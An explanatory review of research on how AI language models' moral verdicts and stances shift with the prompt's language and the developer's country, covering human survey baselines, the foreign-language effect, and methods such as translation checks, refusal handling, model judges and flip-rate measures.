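# How AI models' moral stances vary with the language of the prompt and the country of the developer

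## What is being compared, and why differences might be expected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, readily answer moral questions. Their answers to the same question can depend on the language in which the user writes and the company that built the model.

In an example from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), a man has been seeing a recovering addict for six months, and she is now pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A language model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given this story in English, but backed the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

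The model's answer here is a *verdict*, a judgement on one described case. A *stance* is the side a model takes on a general issue such as euthanasia. Researchers need many answers to establish a stance, because a single reply may depend on incidental wording. Most of the research deals with *contested questions*, such as abortion or the death penalty, on which informed people and whole societies disagree. Unlike sums, these questions have no answer key, so if a model gives two different answers about the paternity test, the difference alone does not tell us which one to correct.

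Researchers also collect different kinds of answers, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. A model could rate euthanasia the same in English and Chinese on a values questionnaire but give opposite judgments in the two languages about a particular dying patient. Stances on governments and states are a third kind, and laws and company rules affect them far more directly than they affect judgments about family quarrels.

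### Two comparisons

One comparison keeps the model and changes the *prompt language*, the language in which the user writes. Any difference must then come from the language, from a translation that shifted the meaning, or from chance variation between runs. (Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *reasoning language* can differ from the prompt language.)

The other comparison keeps the language the same and changes the developer, usually to study *model origin*, the country where the developer is based. But two companies' models also differ in size, training text, the people who rated their answers and the rules those people followed. A difference between one French model and one Chinese model therefore may not be due to the country. Someone who asks ChatGPT in English and DeepSeek in Chinese has changed both the language and the developer, so they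 can't tell which one explains a difference in the answers.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each next piece of a passage from the pieces before it. Nobody marks the text as morally right or wrong, but predicting how an argument about divorce continues requires some grasp of what people who write about divorce tend to think, which may differ between Polish and Swedish writing. The product is a *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *post-training*, the developer turns it into a *chat model*. People write example answers, people or other AI systems rate competing answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Moral views enter at this stage intentionally through the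 developer's written guidelines and unintentionally through the raters' tastes.

English dominates the web, a few other languages such as Chinese, Russian and Spanish have a good deal of text, and many languages with tens of millions of speakers have little. If a model picks up its moral associations separately from each language's text, its answers should differ by language. If it picks up most of them from English and carries them over, its answers in every language should resemble those of English speakers. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies that argue for English-dominant norms of this sort. Both could be partly true of the same model. Post-training can also affect how much answers differ by language, because a developer may train the model towards one set of answers in every language, or may train it mostly in one or two languages without controlling its answers in the rest.

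### Two surveys written for people

To describe a model's values, researchers often borrow questionnaires that social scientists wrote for humans. One is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, based on the theory that people everywhere share a small number of moral concerns but weigh them differently. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second version, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies where psychologists have found most of their subjects.) The MFQ-2 has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One of the authority statements is "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for each foundation is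 the average of its six ratings.

The first version of the questionnaire had a single foundation of fairness, where the second has equality and proportionality. This was a weakness because someone who wants everybody to have the same income and someone who wants hard workers to earn more can both call their view fair. The first version's five-part structure also did not hold up in a study of 27 countries, as the 2026 review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* notes, so a higher score in one country than in another might reflect only a different way of using the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues therefore tested new statements on 25 populations in their local languages. They found that people in rich Western democracies put the least weight on purity and loyalty, and people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco put considerably more, according to a summary in *Moral foundations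 theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*.

The other instrument is the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running series of interviews with national samples. Its eighth wave began in January 2024. The organisers pooled data from the seventh wave with data from a sister project, the European Values Study. According to that project's *new dataset versions*, the combined file covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022. The most useful WVS questions here are about which acts people consider justifiable. Interviewers name an act, such as divorce, and ask whether it can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Respondents pick a number from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This wording comes from *Justifiable* (2021), an entry in the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN).

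On euthanasia, 43.4 per cent of Chinese respondents interviewed in 2018 chose "never justifiable" (World Values Survey, 2023), compared with 17.3 per cent of American respondents in 2017 (World Values Survey, 2024). Almost equal shares chose "always", 11.0 per cent in China and 10.8 per cent in the United States. The average answer was about 4.0 out of 10 in China and 5.4 in the United States. These figures are not weighted to make them properly representative, so the decimals mean little, but weighting is unlikely to explain so large a gap at the "never" end. Answers also vary within each country, so a model that answered 4 in Chinese would match the Chinese average but give an answer that only about 3 per cent of Chinese respondents chose.

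### Differences between countries

Societies disagree about much more than euthanasia. Atari and colleagues recount an older finding that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Few people in Western countries would see either act as a moral question.

The best-known attempt to map such differences with a single test is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. On its website, visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, described in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), the car kills three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal if it stays on course, and its three passengers, a child and two adults, if it swerves. Each session had 13 such scenarios, built from twenty characters who differed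 in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. By 2019 the site had gathered over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries, according to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019).

The researchers extracted nine preferences from these choices. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists them, including preferences for the young over the elderly, more people over fewer, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. The strength of each preference is the difference between two probabilities. If respondents spared the young 70 per cent of the time and the elderly 30 per cent of the time, the preference for the young would be 0.4. Awad and colleagues then grouped countries by how similar they were on all nine preferences and obtained three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. Later work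 on language models, such as *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), reuses these clusters.

The project's public results page rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest, out of 117, scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the scores of four countries:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
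|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that its respondents had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. Because the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a wide gap in the table could correspond to a modest one in actual choices. The respondents were also people who came across a website and chose to play, so they are much less representative than the WVS samples. The ranking of countries is probably more trustworthy than the distances between them. Still, the gap between the United States and China on sparing the young covers more than half the worldwide range, so a model that learned from American and Chinese writers would have learned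 from people with different moral preferences.

### The foreign-language effect

Differences between countries are differences between people, but the paternity-test case is stranger because a single model gave conflicting answers. People's moral choices can also depend on the language they are using. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave people the footbridge dilemma, in which a small train will kill five people unless someone shoves a heavy man from a bridge onto the track to block it. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, the one that saves the most lives. The researchers randomly assigned 317 participants in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the dilemma in their native language or in one they had learned later. Of those who read it in their native language, 20 per cent chose to push, compared with 33 per cent of those who read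 it in a foreign language.

There are some dull explanations for this. People who struggle with a language may answer at random, and random answers would pull a figure of 20 per cent up towards 50. Or the language may bring its culture along, so that an American reading Spanish becomes a little more collectivist. A second experiment with 725 participants tested both ideas. It added the switch dilemma, in which one diverts a trolley from five men to one, and which most people find less upsetting. About 80 per cent made the utilitarian choice there in either language, whereas random answering should have dragged the foreign-language figure down. (With so many already in favour, there was admittedly not much room for an increase.)

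To test the cultural explanation, Costa and colleagues gave the footbridge dilemma to native English speakers with Spanish as a foreign language and native Spanish speakers with English as a foreign language. The English speakers chose to push more often in Spanish (40 per cent, against 18 in English), and the Spanish speakers chose to push more often in English (47 per cent, against 19 in Spanish). If Spanish carried Spanish values with it, both groups should have shifted in the same direction between the languages, but they shifted in opposite directions. The effect came from using a foreign language, and across both groups the share who chose to push rose from 18 per cent in the native language to 44 per cent in the foreign one.

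The effect appears again in later work, but it is smaller and clearest in personal dilemmas like the footbridge, where one harms somebody with one's own hands. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 independent samples with 9,672 people. On average, using a foreign language moved answers towards the utilitarian side by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The figure was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, and the study found no reliable overall effect for impersonal dilemmas like the switch or for judgements of everyday conduct. On a common conversion, the first experiment of 2014 comes to roughly 0.4 on this scale. The second, with its jump from 18 to 44 per cent, comes to 0.7, about twice what one should expect from a typical study of personal dilemmas.

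*Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas, and found that people who know the foreign language better are less likely to choose the utilitarian option. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, likewise found that proficiency matters for personal dilemmas but rarely for impersonal ones. Not every pooled analysis finds that proficiency matters, perhaps because participants in most studies rate their own proficiency.

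The cause of this effect is less settled than its existence. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing the man. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) replicated the pattern, finding an effect on the footbridge dilemma but not on the trolley one. Their data did not fit the emotional explanation, because the foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas and this did not account for the change in judgement. They propose instead that people learn social and moral norms in their native language and have poorer access to them in another.

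The second account has a closer parallel in language models. A model has no childhood, but it learns most of its norms from text in particular languages, and it might apply them less consistently in a language it has seen little of. However, the human effect depends on which language is foreign to the speaker, and it is weak or absent for everyday conduct, so it gives no particular reason to expect that Chinese would make a person or a model kinder to the parents who wanted a paternity test.

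## How a difference between languages or developers is measured

Errors can enter a comparison of languages or developers at every step, from choosing the questions to computing the final number, and some look just like a moral difference.

### Choosing the items

The items depend on the kind of answer a study measures. For verdicts, Li and colleagues took 847 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese collection. For questionnaire answers, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used the MFQ-2 and 19 of the WVS questions on justifiable acts. For stances on governments and states, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, sorted about 13,400 news articles into topics and picked 60 issues. They inserted each issue into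 100 realistic writing requests, such as one asking for a letter to one's boss about it. With three framings and two languages, this produced 36,000 prompts.

The choice of items affects the size of the measured difference. Models' answers vary most when blame is unclear, so a set of ambiguous family quarrels will produce more disagreement between languages than a set of clear wrongs. A few items can also account for much of a score. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This questionnaire uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic and a social axis. Five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57 per cent of the total movement between Spanish and English.

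To check whether each difference depended on a few statements, the researchers recomputed it 10,000 times on random draws from the same statements. They treated it as robust if at least the middle 90 per cent of the results fell on one side of zero. They also ran a second political test, which showed differences between languages too, but in different models and sometimes in the opposite direction. A shift measured on one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about the shift on another.

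### Translating them

A translation can contain errors, and even an accurate one can differ from the original in *register*, the level of formality. Li and colleagues had language models translate the Reddit stories into colloquial Chinese and adapt cultural details where it seemed appropriate. In one story, the narrator watches YouTube clips about a meat smoker and sends a text message about it. In the Chinese version, he browses Little Red Book, a Chinese social network, and sends a WeChat link. The Chinese version reads naturally, but it also moves the story to China, where a model might reasonably assume different customs.

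One way researchers check translations is to have a separate program turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compare the lists. Li and colleagues' Chinese versions averaged 0.71 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, but the score is hard to interpret because good idiomatic translations can score low. For example, their translator turned "frenemy" into "plastic sister", which has roughly the same meaning but shares no words with the original.

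Another check is to translate the text back and compare it with the original. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of interpersonal advice, repeats its analysis using only items that score at least 0.95 on back-translation. It does this separately for each language, because more items pass in some languages than in others and pooling them would change the mix of languages. Back-translation can miss a change of tone, though, and an error in translating back sometimes cancels an error in the first translation.

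A more convincing check is to repeat the study with a different translation. When Li and colleagues used Google Translate, models condemned the narrator less often in Chinese than in English by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points with the original translations. Chance could explain the gap between those figures, but an effect that halves is only modest support for the original finding. Levy Yeyati and colleagues got a firmer result. They used new Spanish and French translations, with 55 of the 62 statements worded differently in the Spanish one, and 12 of the 13 robust differences remained, with the same sign. Before looking at any answers, they had also flagged ten statements whose meaning had shifted in the official Spanish version. Leaving those out reversed none of the robust differences between Spanish and English.

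### Sampling the answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. The same prompt can therefore produce "she was wrong" on one run and "she was right" on the next. To account for this, Haslett and colleagues gave each survey 20 times in each condition and averaged the results. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness but hides how strongly the model leans towards an answer. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards condemning looks the same as one that is almost certain.

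The simplest measure is the difference in condemnation rates:

D = (share condemned in Chinese) − (share condemned in English)

Take an invented example. A model judges one dilemma 100 times in each language, and condemns the person in 60 of the English samples and 48 of the Chinese ones, so D is −12 points. The 95 per cent margin of error for two independent samples is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

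where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of samples. With 0.60, 0.48 and 100 samples each, this comes to about 14 points, so the true difference could be zero. With 1,000 samples each the margin falls to about 4 points, and a 12-point gap would be hard to put down to chance. Even then the result would concern only this dilemma. To learn whether the model is milder in Chinese generally, one needs many dilemmas, not more answers about the same one.

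Taking more samples does not reduce errors caused by a question's layout. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So if a Chinese questionnaire lists "never" first and the English one lists "always" first, the layout alone could produce what looks like a cultural gap. The remedy is to use the same layout in both languages, preferably averaging over both orders.

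### Verdicts and refusals

Most studies make the model choose from fixed labels, which are easy to count but can produce verdicts that the model would not otherwise give. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared forced labels with open replies on Reddit dilemmas. Models put the blame solely on the narrator 38 per cent of the time when asked for a label, but only 9 per cent of the time when given just the story. About a fifth of the replies to the story alone gave no verdict. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot seldom ask for a label, so forced-choice results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

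Refusals are a bigger problem, because models refuse most on contested questions and may refuse more in one language than in another. Suppose a model condemns 50 of 100 people in English and excuses the other 50. In Chinese, it refuses to judge 20 of those it condemned in English and gives the same verdict on everyone else. A researcher who drops refusals from the count would find 30 condemnations out of 80 in Chinese, or 37.5 per cent, and report that the model is 12.5 percentage points more lenient in Chinese, even though it excused nobody it had condemned in English.

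Li and colleagues dropped refusals and malformed answers, which left 762 to 847 valid verdicts per condition on the Reddit stories. Levy Yeyati and colleagues counted a statement only if the model had answered it in both languages. In the invented example, this rule gives 30 out of 80 in each language, a difference of zero, but it discards the 20 cases where the model behaved differently in the two languages. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) codes unrecognisable answers as the neutral middle option, which could make an evasive model look moderate.

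Haslett and colleagues had to leave five of their 20 models out of the main WVS comparison of countries because each refused at least one item, such as abortion, in all 20 attempts. The 15 models that would answer every item may well differ from the other five in their views too. Lim and Röttger's treatment of refusals seems the best of these. They kept refusal as a separate category beside five grades of stance, so a rise in refusals is recorded as such.

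### Model judges

Studies of free text often collect tens of thousands of essays, too many to read by hand, so they usually rely on a *model judge*, a language model that classifies the answers. To choose theirs, Lim and Röttger had trained annotators label 250 English and 250 Chinese answers, then tested six candidate judges against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. It matters more that the two scores are close than that they are high, because errors that differ between languages can create a false difference, while errors that are the same in both mostly make a real difference harder to see. Even with equal scores, a judge could create a false difference by erring towards "favourable" in one language and "critical" in the other.

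Model judges do grade the same content differently across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had them grade identical content in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale of 1 to 5, average grades differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, and were higher in languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in French or Italian. For one newer judge, Qwen3-32B, the range reached 1.28 points on safety questions. The usual way of validating a judge doesn't detect this, because it tests whether the judge ranks the better of two answers higher, and adding half a point to every Hindi answer doesn't change their order. Direct comparisons across languages have a different bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judges mostly favoured the English answer when the question was in English.

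An often-cited figure makes judges look worse than this, perhaps unfairly. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether five older models judged the same content the same way across languages, and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. But all the answers they graded were correct, and kappa falls steeply when nearly every rating is the same. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 rated 97.7 per cent of answers correct and had a kappa of only 0.14, although its raw agreement between languages works out at about 96 per cent.

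Newer judges are more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the decision of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, compared with 13 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. A consistent judge can still be biased, and judges differ in how strictly they grade. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) machine-translated answers back into English and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them on a five-point scale. On a sample of the same answers, Qwen's grades averaged 0.5 points lower than Gemini's, and GPT-5's averaged 0.6 points higher. Scores from studies that use different judges are therefore not comparable.

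Researchers still rarely check AI judges against human readers in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human labels or known correct labels in at least one language, but in some of these that language was English, where a check is least needed. Fifteen papers used judge models from a single family.

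### Comparing the answers

The difference in condemnation rates, D, has a blind spot. In a second invented example, a model judges 100 different cases in each language and condemns 40 both times:

| | Condemned in Chinese | Excused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned in English | 25 | 15 |
| Excused in English | 15 | 45 |

D is zero, yet the verdict changed in 30 cases. The *flip rate* captures this:

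F = (number of cases with different verdicts in the two languages) / (number of cases)

Here F is 30 per cent. By comparison, two judges who each independently condemned 40 per cent of people at random would disagree on 48 per cent of cases. F is always at least the size of D, and equals it only when all the flips go in one direction. D shows whether a model is harsher in English, but F matters more to someone asking the model about their own paternity test.

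Questionnaires produce ratings, so they need another measure. Haslett and colleagues first standardised the answers. From each rating x they subtracted the respondent's own average and divided by the respondent's own standard deviation, which gives z. They then computed the *cosine similarity* between a model's standardised answers z and a person's standardised answers w, summing over all the items:

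cosine similarity = Σ zᵢwᵢ / ( √Σ zᵢ² × √Σ wᵢ² )

The result runs from −1 (opposite patterns) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical patterns). After standardisation, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. The researchers standardised because some respondents give high ratings to everything, and they wanted to compare priorities, such as whether someone puts equality above loyalty. The measure therefore ignores differences in overall permissiveness. If a model rates every act on the WVS list exactly two points more justifiable than a Chinese respondent does, their similarity is still 1.

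A group average can also be a poor guide to the people in it. On the MFQ-2, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. A model that matched the Chinese average perfectly would thus look slightly American on this measure. (The lean towards Americans was substantially larger in every one of the 20 models, so this quirk does not explain it away.)

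For stances, Lim and Röttger compared whole distributions: what share of the answers was wholly favourable, mostly favourable, neutral and so on, with refusals as the sixth category. If P and Q are the distributions in the two languages and M is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Small values can represent noticeable changes. If 60 per cent of answers are critical and 40 per cent favourable in English, and the shares are reversed in Chinese, the JSD is only 0.03. (Some software reports the square root, which would be 0.17.) The JSD does not show which way the answers moved, so one has to look at the distributions to see what changed. It also ignores the order of the categories, so a move from "wholly favourable"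 to "mostly favourable" counts as much as a move to "wholly critical".

### The baseline within one language

Another weakness of JSD and the flip rate is that neither can be negative, so random variation produces a positive score even when language has no effect. Some verdicts will differ between two runs of the same English prompts. Translating a prompt also changes its wording as well as its language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers need to measure how much answers change after rerunning a prompt in the same language, and how much they change after rewording it.

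Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both for moral verdicts, using 2,939 Reddit dilemmas from early 2025, all in English. A language model made small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, and also retold the stories from another point of view, for instance in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. On a smaller set of 100 unaltered stories, the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

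| Model | Three reruns not unanimous | Small edits | New point of view | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits change verdicts little more than rerunning the prompt does. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the first counts a dilemma if any of three runs disagreed, while the second compares one new verdict with the majority of three. This exaggerates the noise in the reruns, and is probably why DeepSeek seems to change more when nothing is edited. Models also chose among several ways of dividing the blame, which allows more flips than a choice between right and wrong. Even so, a flip rate of 20 per cent between English and Chinese would be unremarkable compared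 with the changes that retelling a dilemma in English can cause.

The noise also varies between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 per cent of the time when identical prompts were repeated days or weeks later, while a model called Luna did so 85.6 per cent of the time. A flip rate of 14 per cent between two languages would therefore be almost entirely real for Sonnet but could be pure chance for Luna.

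Translation changes every sentence, so the fairest baseline for a difference between languages is the effect of rewording every sentence within one language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues machine-translated the English questionnaire into German and back, and did the same with the Spanish and French versions. Rewording the English version moved four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.5 units on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. Most of the differences they had found between languages were no larger than that. One of them, a shift of 2.1 units between English and Spanish in GPT-3.5, disappeared when they compared the reworded versions. The same model's much larger shifts between English and French shrank but remained. Rerunning the prompts had been a more lenient test, since all but one of the 13 robust differences were more than twice their standard deviation across runs.

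Comparing developers from different countries requires a baseline for how much models from the same country differ. Any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models, two American and two Chinese, agreed on only 63 to 77 per cent of the dilemmas, so an American and a Chinese model would often disagree even if country had no effect. Lim and Röttger tested two models from each country, too few to give much idea of how much models from one country normally differ. Haslett and colleagues tested ten from each, which is much better, but their statistical test treats each pairing of a person with a model as a separate observation, giving more than 20,000 observations on the MFQ-2. The relevant sample for a claim about countries is still ten models against ten, several of them from the same companies, so the study's very small p-values for model origin overstate the certainty.

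## How one model's verdicts change with the language of the prompt

Researchers first compared moral verdicts across languages on models that are now obsolete. Those early studies are still useful because later work has not fully solved a problem they faced. A model may change its verdict in another language because it misunderstood the question, and misunderstanding is most likely in languages with little text on the web.

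### Early tests with classic dilemmas

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and the September 2023 version of ChatGPT. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They translated the dilemmas from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili with Google Translate.

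In the first part of the study, each model chose between "should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide" 30 times for each dilemma in each language, with the options in every possible order. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 30 times in 22 of the 28 combinations of dilemma and language, ChatGPT in 15 and Llama 2 in 6. But a model that answers consistently within each language can still give different answers in different languages. On one dilemma, about a man called Rajesh, GPT-4's usual answer in most other languages was the opposite of its English one. ChatGPT's answers in English and Hindi conflicted on all four dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, these results are weak evidence of how often verdicts change in general.

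The second part had correct answers. The researchers added a rule to each prompt, for instance that loyalty to a friend comes before professional impartiality, and told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly by that rule. The rules came in opposed pairs, so a model that ignored them and always gave the same answer would score about 50 per cent. These are the percentages of correct answers, from 432 prompts per language:

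| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Swahili | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 41.2 | 60.6 | 50.7 |
| ChatGPT | 58.8 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 51.8 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the three models in every language, and Agarwal and colleagues call it the most consistent. But its accuracy was 30 points lower in Hindi than in English, while ChatGPT's scores stayed within about 10 points of each other. ChatGPT's scores varied less only because it barely followed the rules in any language.

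All three models did poorly in Hindi and Swahili. If GPT-4 often failed to apply an explicit rule in Hindi, a different verdict in Hindi might reflect confusion rather than a different moral view. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which it was. The problem seems to persist to some degree in later models, since *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral explanations were shorter in Hindi than in English or Chinese and contained weaker signs of moral values. The amount of text available in each language can't fully explain the problem, because GPT-4 did slightly worse in Chinese than in Swahili.

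Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, extended the comparison to 107 languages and 19 models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. They turned the Moral Machine's pictures of self-driving cars into 460 text scenarios, which varied the age, gender, fitness, status, species and number of the potential victims. They used Google Translate to put the scenarios into the other languages. Because many models refuse to choose who should die, the researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to "it should save", and had the model complete it.

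Every model's preferences varied with the language. Jin and colleagues measured this variation as a standard deviation across languages, which ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4's was 15.8. Their formula seems to combine all six preferences. If so, and if the units are percentage points, the typical spread on any one preference was about 6 to 10 points. With a spread of 10 points, a model that saved the young 70 per cent of the time on average would commonly do so between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the language.

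Some of that spread would have appeared without any change of language. When the researchers reworded the scenarios in five ways in each of 14 languages, two Llama 3 models gave the same answer to any two wordings 81 per cent of the time. Culture also doesn't easily explain why a model behaved similarly in certain groups of languages. Llama 3.1 70B had similar preferences in English, Finnish and Chinese. In a second group, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, it valued animals' lives more than it did in other languages. Chance differences in translation could produce groups like these.

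Jin and colleagues also asked whether models are worse aligned with speakers of smaller languages. For each language, they compared a model's six preferences (m) with those of Moral Machine respondents from the countries where people speak it (h):

misalignment = √ Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²

Each preference runs from 0 to 1, so the score runs from 0 (identical preferences) to about 2.45. For most models, the score did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but also 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic. The researchers conclude that there is no strong evidence of "language inequality" on these dilemmas.

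That seems to conflict with GPT-4's trouble in Hindi and Swahili, but the two studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model could apply a rule, while Jin and colleagues tested how closely its choices resembled people's. A model that barely understands a language can still do well on some dimensions of the second measure. If it chose at random, it would save each group about half the time, which is fairly close to people's own preferences on some of the six dimensions. GPT-4o mini had the worst score mainly because its choices were too one-sided. For example, it always saved humans over animals. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to the amount of text, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but relatively little text on the web. The finding is therefore only limited reassurance for speakers of less-resourced languages, because it doesn't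 show that models understand dilemmas in those languages equally well.

### Everyday conflicts

People ask chatbots about family quarrels more often than about whom a self-driving car should kill. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 Reddit posts in English and Chinese. Reddit users had blamed the narrator in 454 posts and cleared the narrator in the other 393. Each model had to say whether the narrator had behaved badly and explain why.

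The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen 3. On posts where the forum blamed the narrator, DeepSeek and Qwen condemned the narrator over 20 per cent less often in Chinese than in English, while Claude barely changed. DeepSeek had agreed with the forum on 69 per cent of these posts in English and Qwen on 56 per cent, so both were further from the forum's view in Chinese.

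Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because it would make some verdicts milder and others harsher, and the verdicts here mostly became milder. Translation is a more plausible explanation, because DeepSeek R1 translated all the posts as well as judging them, and it may have made the narrators' behaviour sound milder. But Claude read the same Chinese texts and hardly changed its verdicts, so a softer translation can't fully explain the change unless Claude was unusually insensitive to it.

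The 20 per cent figure also comes from the two most affected models, on the posts where verdicts had the most room to become milder. The team's later study found an average drop of 5.6 points (2.6 with Google Translate), which is a better guide to the typical effect. In that study, Li and colleagues also separated the effect of the story's language from that of the language in which the model reasons, and found that the reasoning language changed verdicts about twice as much.

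Basu and colleagues used shorter, more general questions. They asked five models 100 moral questions, such as whether one should always tell the truth, in six languages, and graded how well the models justified their answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 4.99 out of 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.98. But a model could say yes in English and no in Swahili and get full marks for both, so these scores are almost no evidence of whether its views changed.

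The same study does suggest that language could change a verdict by changing the facts a model assumes. Some of its questions were about acts that are legal only in some countries, such as owning a gun. When asked in Chinese, Qwen3 often assumed that the user lived in China and answered according to Chinese law alone. Similarly, a model given a story in Chinese about a family quarrel could assume that the people involved live in China, even if the story never says so, and may then judge them by the customs it associates with China.

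### Homosexuality, abortion and other named controversies

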